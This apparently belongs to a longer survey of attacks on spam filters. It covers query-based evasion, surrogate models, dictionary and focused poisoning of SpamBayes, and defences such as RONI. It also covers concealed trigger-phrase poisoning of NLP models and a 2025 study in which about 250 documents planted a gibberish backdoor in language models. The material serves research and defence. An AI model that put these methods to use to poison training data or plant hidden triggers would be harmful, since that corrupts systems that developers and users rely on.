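The method of gradual changes fails against filters that record only whether a word occurs, because a word can't be partly present. Even finding out whether a word counts for or against a message can be very hard. An attacker can prove which it is with a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word, one blocked and the other delivered.

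Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof builds a filter from subset sum, the known hard problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. Each number becomes the weight of a word, the target becomes the threshold, and one more word is added with a weight of 0.5. That word can change a verdict only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly the threshold.

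For example, suppose the weights are 3, 5 and 8 and the threshold is 11. A message containing the words worth 3 and 8 is delivered, but adding the word with the tiny weight gets it blocked. If the threshold is 12, no combination adds up to exactly 12, so the word with the tiny weight never changes the result. Three words are easy to check, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional word. The problem would be just as hard for someone who could read the weights.

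Lowd and Meek's algorithm lets a spammer disguise a message with few changes, without learning whether each word raises or lowers its spam score. It works when every change counts equally. The algorithm starts with the changes that turn the spammer's preferred message into one the filter is known to deliver. It drops any change the message can get through without, tries to replace any two changes with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither helps.

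Suppose the spam scores 2.5 above the threshold and the available good words weigh −3, −2, −1 and −1. The attacker does not know the weights and starts with a version that contains the last three words and was delivered.

| Good words in the test message | Distance from threshold | Verdict | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, −1 | −1.5 | delivered | starts here |
| −1, −1 | +0.5 | blocked | puts −2 back |
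| −2, −1 | −0.5 | delivered | drops one −1 |
| −2 | +0.5 | blocked | puts the other −1 back |
| −1 (the dropped word, in place of the pair) | +1.5 | blocked | keeps the pair |
| −3 (in place of the pair) | −0.5 | delivered | replaces the pair |
| none | +2.5 | blocked | stops with one word |

Six queries have reduced three added words to one, the fewest possible here. In general, the algorithm never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. To see why, suppose the spam scores G above the threshold, the best disguise uses m words, and the attacker's list still has more than 2m words, none of them shared with the best disguise. The m words together weigh at least G, so the heaviest weighs at least G/m. Removing any one word from the attacker's list gets the message blocked, so the remaining words weigh less than G in total. At least 2m words remain, enough for m pairs, so at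 least one pair weighs less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the heaviest word from the best disguise shortens the list and still gets the message delivered, so the algorithm could not yet have stopped. Lowd and Meek's full proof also covers lists that share words with the best disguise.

The algorithm can stop before it finds the smallest set of words. If a spam scores 9.5 above the threshold, adding two words of weight −5 is enough. An attacker who starts with three words of weight −4 can't remove one, because the other two total only −8, and can't replace two of them with one word of weight −5, because the total would be only −9. The algorithm therefore stops at three words, 50% above the minimum.

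### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of the algorithm on their two Hotmail filters. It skipped tests that earlier answers had made unnecessary and considered far fewer pairs. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, always with the same ideal spam. The three word lists were a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 random English words.

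| Filter and word list | Words changed, median (most) | Queries, median (most) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 (761) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 (759) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 (72) | 10,000 (95,000) |
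| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 (64) | 9,000 (78,000) |

In every combination, the median disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more, within the guaranteed factor of two. Using a list of 1,000 words instead of the dictionary cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more. Against the maximum entropy filter, it added only two words to the median disguise. With a short list, every successful run against that filter took fewer than 100,000 queries, the number Lowd and Meek elsewhere considered reasonable for a mailing of 10 million. The dictionary runs usually took more.

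The medians exclude runs in which the simulated attacker found no pair of messages that differed in one word and got different verdicts, so they describe only the more vulnerable cases. The attacker failed to find such a pair in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. It could change only words in the body of a message, and other features sometimes decided the verdict regardless. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could get round this by editing the subject line or starting with different messages.

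The search also finds a disguise for only one message, whereas a First-N list helps with many. The search would therefore suit a spammer who sends the same text to millions of people better than one who keeps rewriting it.

### Filters with curved boundaries

Instead of computing a weighted sum, some filters accept any message within a certain distance of normal mail and block the rest, so their boundary is a sphere. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or delivered region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

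Mapping such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead search directly for a disguise that requires little change. One version of their search covers the case where the blocked region is convex and the size of a disguise is measured as the weighted sum of its changes.

1. Choose a cost between the highest known to be too low and the lowest known to be enough.
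2. Starting from the ideal spam, spend that whole amount on one feature, first upwards and then downwards, and test both messages. Do this for every feature.
3. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every mixture of these changes, so the disguise has to cost more. If it delivers one, that message is the new best disguise.
4. Repeat until the two costs are close enough together.

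With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. An attacker who initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,024 and wants to get within 10% of it needs at most seven rounds, or 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, so an attacker could not do much better in this case. For a linear filter, the starting messages can rule out up to half of the directions.

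If the delivered region is the convex one, testing one feature at a time is not enough, because a mixture of changes may get through when none of the single changes does. Nelson and colleagues used a random walk through the delivered region, repeatedly cutting away the parts furthest from the ideal spam. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. With 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, too many for any spammer to send, although the method counts as efficient in theory.

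The way the attacker measures cost also matters. If cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the blocked region is convex, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)] to the power (D − 2)/2

where D is the number of features and ε is the permitted excess over the minimum cost. With 100 features, getting within 10% takes at least 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of two takes over a million. Yet the simple search above still gets within a factor of ten. A bound of this kind protects a filter only from attackers who insist on a nearly perfect disguise, and a spammer who can tolerate fifty extra words is not one of them.

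Both the algorithms and the bounds assume that features vary continuously and that the attacker can test any combination of values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker would have to write an email that produces the desired values, which is generally difficult.

### Practising on a copy

Queries are less of a constraint if the attacker uses them to build a surrogate model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) compares an attacker who knows the whole classifier with one who knows only its type and features. The less informed attacker collects similar data, such as spam and legitimate email from another source, and trains a surrogate on it. If the attacker can see the real classifier's outputs, they use those to label the collected messages, so the surrogate reproduces the classifier's mistakes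 too. Researchers later copied a commercial filter made by Proofpoint in much this way.

The attacker then changes the message step by step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, within a limit on the total change. For a linear filter, the weights give this direction. For neural networks and other nonlinear models, the attacker has to recalculate it after every step, but this takes no further queries because the attacker owns the surrogate. The attacker can reuse one set of labelled messages for any number of later attacks, and the queries can look like ordinary mail. In the searches that Nelson and colleagues describe, by contrast, every test is a variation on the message the attacker wants to send, which makes the purpose easier to detect.

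A disguise that works on the surrogate must also work on the real filter. Biggio and colleagues advise against stopping as soon as the score crosses the threshold, since a slight adjustment of the threshold would block such an attack. A margin also allows for errors in the surrogate. Suppose a spam message scores 2.5 above the threshold and the surrogate gives three good words a weight of −3 each. Adding one word is enough to get the message past the surrogate, but adding all three gets it past the real filter even if their true weights average only −0.84.

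A surrogate can also be badly wrong about messages unlike any it was trained on, and an attacker who keeps changing a message to lower its score may end up with one of them. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that favours changes that make the message more like known legitimate examples. This usually requires more changes but makes the result more likely to transfer. They tested the method on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, so their results do not show how well it transfers between spam filters. Meyer's SpamBayes test is a reason for caution, because its result depended on whose mail had trained the filter.

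### Text composed for a filter that reads sequences

Like CRM114, filters based on data compression take sequences into account. They learn how likely each character is to follow the preceding few in spam and in ham, then assign a message to the class whose model better predicts its characters. The effect of an added word therefore depends on its position.

In *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), Burago and Lowd showed how to generate text that gets a spam past a compression-based spam filter when added to the message. They assumed that the attacker has a sample of mail with the same statistics as the filter's training mail. Their best method records which character sequences are more common in additions that get a spam delivered than in additions that do not, and generates new text from the difference. Because the added text is new each time, the filter cannot simply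 learn to recognise one fixed paragraph.

Their filter had an error rate of about 2% on the SpamAssassin collection of 6,046 messages. The attack disguised every spam message that the filter had caught. They say in their introduction that the median spam had to be 11% longer, but their detailed results give 8% for the median and 11% for the mean. Text that merely imitated ham made the median message 70% longer. The generated text was mostly broken words and fragments, which a human reader would find odd.

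The low figures are for a very well-informed attacker. Burago and Lowd prepared the attack on the same mail collection they used to train the filter. They also kept generating characters until the filter accepted the message, which requires a verdict for each new character or a perfect copy of the filter. Their filter used only three characters of context, whereas such filters work best with six to eight. The attack worked equally well on models with longer contexts, so the short context probably matters less than access to the training mail.

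### Choosing features with evasion in mind

Designers often reduce the number of words that a filter examines, to save time and memory. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, point out that this may leave accuracy on ordinary mail unchanged but make the filter easier to evade, because a spammer has to change fewer words. They propose choosing the set of features that maximises

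accuracy on ordinary mail + λ × average minimum number of changes needed to evade

where λ sets how much the designer cares about evasion. Suppose one set of words gives an accuracy of 0.98 but lets spam through after three changes, and another gives 0.97 and requires nine. With λ at 0.005, the totals are 0.995 and 1.015, so the designer picks the less accurate set. Ordinary feature selection would have picked the other.

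The method adds or removes one feature at a time, retraining the filter and simulating the attack again after each change. Zhang and colleagues knew of no way to estimate resistance to evasion without simulating attacks, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary feature selection. The choice of features is also only as good as the designer's guess about what the attacker can change and how hard each change is.

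An easier indicator to compute for linear filters is how evenly the weights are spread. Zhang and colleagues describe a scale on which four equal weights score 1, weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 score 0.4, and a filter that relies on a single word scores 0. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's finding that the maximum entropy filter, which gave a few good words very large weights, was easier to beat than naive Bayes.

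### What a mail service changes

A real mail service breaks several of the assumptions behind these query counts, including the assumption that an attacker can send unlimited test messages. If a provider allowed 500 test messages per account per day, the median dictionary attack on naive Bayes would take 522 days with one account, or one day with 522 accounts. The median attack on maximum entropy with 1,000 random words would take 18 days with one account. Limits on accounts therefore matter most against attackers who want the best disguise, and much less against those who start with a short list of likely words.

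The attacker also has to guess which features the filter uses. A filter may use the sender's reputation or the server's address as well as the words, and changing the text will not reveal or offset a feature that the attacker does not control. The failed runs in the Hotmail test give some idea of how often this could matter, though those filters were trained in 2004 and current filters use different information.

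Verdicts may also be hidden or unreliable. In a search by repeated halving, a single wrong verdict sends the rest of the search to the wrong place. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, a seven-step search along one line has about a 48% chance of getting every verdict right. The attacker can largely correct for this by repeating each test, so wrong verdicts slow the search but do not stop it, although withholding verdicts altogether would.

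All the query counts assume that the filter stays the same during the attack. If the provider retrains it halfway through, the attacker may have ruled out a disguise that would now work, or kept one that no longer does. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today would be of any use tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues left open whether an efficient search is possible against a filter that learns from the queries. Such a filter could learn to recognise the attacker's tests. But an attacker who owns the test accounts can also mark the tests as legitimate, and a filter that trusts those labels would learn to accept similar messages.

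## Corrupting what a filter learns from, 2004 to 2026

A filter that learns from its users' mail also learns from the spam they receive, so an attacker can send mail that changes the filter itself instead of disguising one message at a time. Filter developers and vendors argued for years about whether this worked, partly because they used the term "Bayesian poisoning" for two different things.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

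Some people used "poisoning" to mean adding innocent words to a spam message so that the filter delivers it, which is evasion. Others meant changing what the filter learns: when padded spam is reported, the filter starts to treat the innocent words as signs of spam, which counts against legitimate mail that contains them. Graham-Cumming called these type I and type II attacks in his 2006 review, but people kept using the term loosely. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, still listed Wittel and Wu's experiment as poisoning, although Wittel and Wu had added words to the message being tested, not to the training mail.

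In December 2002, Graham argued that spammers cannot know which words mark one person's legitimate mail. This is a reason to doubt that evasion will work, but it has less force against type II attacks, because an attacker who can put a whole dictionary into the training mail does not need to know which words matter to the victim.

Vendors' opinions of poisoning matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, warned that it worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little if any success. Users disagreed too. In May 2004 one of them told the SpamBayes mailing list that spammers had begun adding short stories and lists of innocent words, and that the filter now rated more than half of the spam no higher than suspect. Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, replied that he got lots of spam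 and had no such problem. He asked whether the user was still training the filter on the spam it misjudged. Lowd and Meek's experiment later confirmed that such retraining helps against padded messages, but a type II attack depends on users training the filter on the attacker's spam.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured the type II effect in a 2004 report from Dalhousie University. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter, which Bhowmick and Hazarika identify as SpamBayes. According to Graham-Cumming, the filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Precision also falls when a filter catches less spam, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much legitimate mail was lost. But Graham-Cumming found from the data that the poisoned filter leaned towards classifying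 messages as spam.

The Dalhousie researchers proposed ignoring common words, or moving a word's score towards a neutral 0.5 if an attacker could easily guess that the victim uses that word. That would help against an attacker who uses a short list of common words, but not against one who also includes the rare words.

### Diluting the evidence of spam

Graham-Cumming also tried a new form of poisoning, meant to get spam delivered. If a naive Bayes filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages, 300 of which contain a word, and then learns from 9,000 more without it, the share of spam containing the word falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and the word becomes weaker evidence of spam.

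He trained a filter on SpamAssassin's public mail collection and ran 10,075 of his own messages through it. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. Without an attack, it caught 99.80% of the spam. He then mixed in spam messages whose only text was a random eight-letter word. Each had the header of a real spam message, so the filter always classified it as spam and learned from it.

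With 100 of these messages for every real spam message, the filter caught just under 97% of the real spam. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get about 100 spam messages delivered, or more than 3,000 for each one. A filter could defeat the attack by deleting rarely seen words from its records or by not training on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to counter.

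### Correctly labelled spam that damages the filter

Two years later, Nelson and colleagues found an attack on SpamBayes that needed far fewer messages. Their "contamination assumption" was that the attacker can send messages that the victim will use to train the filter. In their scenario, an organisation filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, for example weekly.

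This assumption is easy to satisfy. An organisation that trains on all incoming mail will train on the attacker's messages too. Careful labelling by hand does not help, because the attack messages are spam and belong in the spam training set. If the organisation trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the filter misjudges, which the researchers thought might be possible.

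They assumed that the attacker could write any text in the body of a message but had only a little control over the header, and that the victim always labelled the attack messages as spam. The attacker therefore did not need to break into anything, know the filter's weights or deceive the person labelling the messages.

### How SpamBayes scores a word and a message

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (ham) to 1 (spam):

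word score = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. A word that appears in the same fraction of spam and ham messages scores 0.5.

Scores based on only a few messages are unreliable, so SpamBayes moves them towards a default:

smoothed score = [s × x + N(w) × word score] / [s + N(w)]

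Here x is the default score, s is the strength of the default, and N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word. To score a message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests. If p is the product of the n word scores and L = −ln p, the calculation comes to:

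H = p × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!]

S is the same calculation with each word score f replaced by 1 − f. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes classifies messages that score up to 0.15 as ham and those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest as unsure.

### Why rare words carry the attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam messages that each contain an entire dictionary. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack, so the best attack message would contain every possible word.

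Suppose an organisation has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and an attacker adds 101 dictionary messages. Before the attack, one word occurs in 20 ham and 2 spam messages, and another in 500 ham and 50 spam messages. Without smoothing, both start with a score of 0.09.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Ham messages containing it | 20 | 500 |
| Spam messages containing it, before and after | 2 → 103 | 50 → 151 |
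| Score before the attack | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Score after the attack | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The attack adds 101 to both spam counts. This multiplies the rare word's count by about fifty but only triples the common word's.

The attack puts every word in the dictionary into at least 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%. The filter treats a word as evidence of spam if it occurs in a larger share of the spam than of the legitimate mail. Any dictionary word found in less than about 2% of the legitimate mail will therefore count as evidence of spam after the attack, even if it was evidence of legitimate mail before. A word found in 10% of the legitimate mail is still evidence that a message is legitimate, but weaker evidence than before.

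The effect on a whole message depends on its mix of rare and common words. The scores below are for a message with three words that each scored 0.09 before the attack.

| Words in the message | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any three, before the attack | 0.01 | ham |
| Three common words, after | 0.11 | ham |
| One rare and two common, after | 0.40 | unsure |
| Two rare and one common, after | 0.73 | unsure |
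| Three rare words, after | 0.94 | spam |

Legitimate mail is full of technical terms, place names and other words that each occur in only a few messages. Before the attack, these words are some of the filter's best evidence that a message is genuine. Any particular rare word is unlikely to occur in the next message, so the attacker uses a dictionary, which includes tens of thousands of them.

Smoothing gives little protection because it changes a word's score less as the word occurs in more messages, and the attacker supplies the extra messages. Suppose a word has occurred in one ham message and no spam, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. Its smoothed score is 0.25, because one message is weak evidence. After the attack, it has occurred in 102 messages, nearly all of them spam, and its smoothed score is 0.99.

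### The 1% result and the size of the messages

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on mail from the TREC 2005 collection, which combines email from the energy company Enron with added spam. They used inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Their two word lists were an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of USENET posts.

Using the USENET list, 101 attack messages (1% of the inbox) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of the legitimate mail as spam or unsure. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings that people use in email. A simulated attack with every possible word soon made the filter treat all legitimate mail as spam. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from continuing to use the filter once attack messages made up 1% of the inbox.

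The 1% figure is a share of messages, not of text. At 204 attack messages, about 2% of the inbox, the USENET attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens (words and word-like fragments) as all the original mail, and the spelling-dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. These ratios imply that an ordinary message averaged about 290 tokens and that each attack message was more than 300 times as long. At nine bytes per word, a message containing the whole dictionary would be almost 900 kilobytes.

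A filter could refuse to learn from such long messages. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) told the SpamBayes mailing list about the attack, which he described as loading spam with huge dictionaries. He wondered how big the messages would have to be and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each one. He also wrote that he had not seen spammers use this kind of attack in the four years since the Dalhousie report.

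A limit on message length would force the attacker to send more messages but would not stop the attack. If the filter ignored messages of more than 5,000 words, the attacker could divide the dictionary among 20 messages and send each one 101 times. That would take 2,020 messages, or 17% of the enlarged training set. The score of the rare word in the earlier example would still rise from 0.09 to 0.79. An attack of this size is much easier to notice, and a provider could block the sender before retraining.

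### Making one expected message disappear

A focused attack aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid, so it needs far fewer words. The attacker can include the names of the competitor's products and employees, and can guess more of the wording because bids often follow a template.

Nelson and colleagues simulated this with inboxes of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. For each target, the attacker guessed each word correctly with a fixed probability and sent 300 attack messages. They describe 300 as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attack succeeded 32% of the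 time.

The researchers later repeated the experiment using only targets with more than 100 tokens and let the attacker know a fixed share of each target's tokens. When the attacker knew half of them, 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 caused the filter to classify more than 90% of the targets as spam or unsure. The attack was probably more reliable on longer targets because even a partial guess covered many words.

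An attacker who guesses only some of the words in a message can still succeed, because the scores of the missed words barely change. In the earlier example of 101 attack messages, a rare word's score rises from 0.09 to 0.83 if the attack includes it. If the attack omits the word, its score falls only from 0.091 to 0.089, because the total number of spam messages has grown slightly.

A focused attacker has to know roughly what email the victim is about to receive, while a dictionary attacker needs to know only the victim's language. The focused attacker must also get the attack messages into the training mail before the target email arrives. But a focused attack is much harder to notice, because its messages can be of normal length and the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual.

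Nelson and colleagues expected attacks to become more powerful if the victim labelled some of the attacker's messages as ham. They later tested this by putting the text of legitimate messages under headers typical of a particular spammer. A recipient may see nothing to report and leave such a message in the inbox, and the filter then learns to associate its header with legitimate mail. When these messages, labelled as ham, made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misjudged more than 80% of later spam with similar headers, up from about 10%. Attackers can also try to supply the labels themselves, as spammers did by filing false user reports at Gmail.

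### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which checks whether learning from a new message makes the filter worse.

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing mail for training and another 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on those messages plus the new one.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 test messages.
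4. Repeat this with five different draws, and discard the new message if the average damage is large.

Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The small training sets make the damage easy to see, because a single dictionary message is one of only 21. They also make the test erratic, since even ordinary spam could make the filter misclassify several more messages. In a later test with larger samples, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Without attacks, a filter trained on the mail RONI kept recognised 95% of ham instead of 97%, but caught 87% of spam instead of 80%. Testing every message this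 way took about a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

RONI failed against focused attacks because the damage does not appear until the target message arrives. If none of the 50 test messages mentions the competing company, a filter trained to treat its name as a sign of spam makes no extra mistakes on them. In the later test, RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. An attacker might also weaken the defence by splitting a dictionary among many messages, because RONI tests each message separately and each part would do less damage.

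The other defence leaves the attack messages in the training mail and moves the thresholds for ham and spam. Half of the mail trains a filter, which then scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, the defence calculates:

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

The value g is the share of spam among messages on the wrong side of t, and it rises as t rises. One version sets the ham threshold where g is 0.05 and the spam threshold where g is 0.95. If an attack raised every score by the same amount, the thresholds would rise with them and the verdicts would stay the same.

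With these thresholds, SpamBayes never classified ham as spam in the dictionary attacks, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. However, it marked almost all spam as unsure even when attack messages made up just 1% of the inbox, which left the user to sort out the spam by hand. Spam already scored close to 1 and could hardly go any higher, so the attack mainly raised the scores of ham towards 1.

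### Separating the attack from the real spam

RONI needs some clean, correctly labelled mail to start from. An organisation that sets up its first filter after an attack has begun may not have any. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for both this situation and retraining in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*. Ordinary naive Bayes has one list of word frequencies for all spam, so the attack messages distort it. Their filter can divide the messages labelled as spam into two groups, each with its own list.

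The filter starts one group with the word frequencies of all the mail labelled as spam, and the other with those of the ham. It then calculates how likely each message is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to recalculate both groups' word frequencies, and repeats both steps until the frequencies settle. Suppose "pills" makes up 2% of the words in the spam-like group and 0.1% in the ham-like group, and "meeting" the reverse. A message with "pills" once and "meeting" three times is 400 times as likely in the ham-like group, so its words count almost entirely towards that group's frequencies. The filter then discards the group whose messages look mostly like ham.

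Adding a second list slightly improves the fit to almost any collection of messages, so the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide whether the improvement justified the added complexity. They kept two lists at every attack strength they tested.

The researchers trained filters on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC 2005 collection and added up to 100,000 attack messages. Each attack message was as long as a real spam message and consisted of words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham. When the filter started from clean mail, the method kept accuracy around 90% at every attack strength. When the first training set already contained attack messages, the method performed about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

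Ordinary naive Bayes lost accuracy rapidly only when there were more than about 20,000 attack messages, about two and a half times the number of real spam messages. These attack messages were of normal length and contained roughly 1.25 times as much text as the original mail. The 1% attack on SpamBayes used only 101 dictionary messages, but they were far longer and together contained about 3.5 times as much text as the original inbox. The two filters count words differently, so the comparison is rough, but both attacks needed more text than the victim's own mail contained.

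Miller and colleagues did not test focused attacks. If an attacker added a few of a competitor's product names to otherwise ordinary spam, the messages would probably stay in the spam-like group, because most of their words belong there. The method could also mistake a new style of real spam for an attack. The researchers suggested that the two might be told apart because an attack should look more like ham.

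### Guarantees for spam filters and sentiment models

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against better ones. In 2017 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, which estimates the most damage that any attack of a given size could do. They applied the method to Enron spam and IMDB film reviews. Spam filters and sentiment classifiers can both work by weighting words, so a method of poisoning one can work on the other.

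In their model, the defender discards training examples that look abnormal, for instance because they lie too far from the average example with the same label, and then trains on the rest. The attacker can add a fraction ε of new examples and choose both their content and their labels. The most damage is limited by the smallest value, over all possible classifiers, of:

average loss on clean data + ε × loss on the worst example that passes the check

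The loss measures how badly a classifier misjudges an example. If a classifier does well on the clean data and no example that passes the check can give it a very large loss, the attacker can do little harm. The guarantee is approximate because it requires a lot of data and assumes the check does not discard clean examples that matter.

Two of the study's image datasets withstood poisoning well. For the film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Text is probably easier to poison because it has thousands of possible words, and an example can use many of them slightly more or less often than average without looking abnormal overall.

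In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then designed attacks to get past such checks. They placed the poisoned examples close together so that none stood out, and made each one satisfy the conditions a detector would check. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The checks defeated older attacks that had not been designed to avoid them.

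These attackers had more control than the one in the SpamBayes experiments. They could choose labels as well as text, and they knew the clean training data when they prepared their examples. Someone who only sends email is unlikely to have this much control. It is more plausible where a company trains a sentiment model on public reviews, because a reviewer supplies both the text and the star rating that serves as its label.

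### Phrases that switch a verdict

A general rise in errors is easy to notice and may lead the model's operator to retrain it. Wallace, Zhao, Feng and Singh studied a less visible attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021). They wanted a sentiment model to classify ordinary text normally but label any text containing a chosen trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive.

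The simplest way to make a sentiment model classify texts that mention James Bond as positive is to add reviews containing his name to the training data and label them all positive. Anyone who notices the misclassifications can search the training data for the name and delete those reviews. Wallace and colleagues therefore produced poisoned examples that never mention it. They calculated how training on an example would change the model's classification of texts containing the name, then replaced words in the example to maximize that change. Fifty such examples were enough to make the model frequently classify texts that mentioned James Bond as positive.

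The attacker had to get those 50 labelled examples into the training set and needed a model to run the calculations on. In another experiment, poisoned training text made a language model write negative text after the phrase "Apple iPhone", so the name of a company's product can serve as a trigger. Wallace and colleagues proposed three defences, which reduced accuracy or required people to inspect more examples. A check like RONI would probably miss the attack unless its test messages happened to contain the trigger. RONI missed focused attacks on SpamBayes for the same reason.

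A trading firm that never retrains its ready-made sentiment model could still be using one that somebody poisoned before the firm got it, and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the trigger planted in it.

### A share of the data or a fixed number of documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a case where larger training sets were not safer from poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The SpamBayes and film-review experiments had measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that larger sets are safer. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) from scratch, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase.

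Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words. A hundred of these documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

SpamBayes behaves similarly with a word that never occurs in clean mail. If A attack messages contain the word and no other message does, its unsmoothed score is 1 and its smoothed score is (s × x + A)/(s + A). With x = 0.5 and s = 1, ten attack messages give the word a score of 0.95, whether the filter has learned from ten thousand messages or ten million. To change the score of a word that people already use, the attacker has to outweigh their messages, so the number of attack messages needed grows with the amount of mail. A language model learns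 very differently, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why a rare trigger might need a fixed number of examples.

The attacker in the language-model study had to get about 250 documents into the training text but did not need to control any labels. Developers collect much of that text from public web pages, so publishing the documents online might be enough if the developers do not filter them out. A company name would be harder to use as a trigger than a rare phrase, because the training text already contains many ordinary uses of it. The researchers planted only simple behaviour and did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

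## What attackers are known to have done to filters in service

Nearly all the experiments above used filters that the researchers had trained themselves. Evidence about filters that protect real mail is less complete. Mail providers see the attacks on their own filters but seldom publish figures. Researchers who attack a commercial filter can document every step, which proves that the attack is possible but not that criminals use it. Security companies collect real spam and phishing (messages and web pages that imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money), but they have to infer the senders' methods from what they collect.

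### False votes in favour of spam

The best evidence of poisoning by real spammers concerns user reports. Webmail providers let users mark messages as spam or "not spam" and treat these reports as labels, so anyone who controls enough accounts can supply labels.

Spammers at a large webmail provider used bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts, which voted "not spam" on incoming spam so the servers that sent it could keep sending for longer. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) called this vote gaming in *Spam or ham?* and studied it in four months of the provider's voting data.

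Suppose a provider blocks a server once 80% of the votes on its mail are "spam". If 90 real users vote "spam" and 10 vote "not spam", the provider blocks the server. If bots add 20 "not spam" votes, the spam share falls to 75% and the provider doesn't block it. The spammer needs only enough bot votes to offset the recipients who vote.

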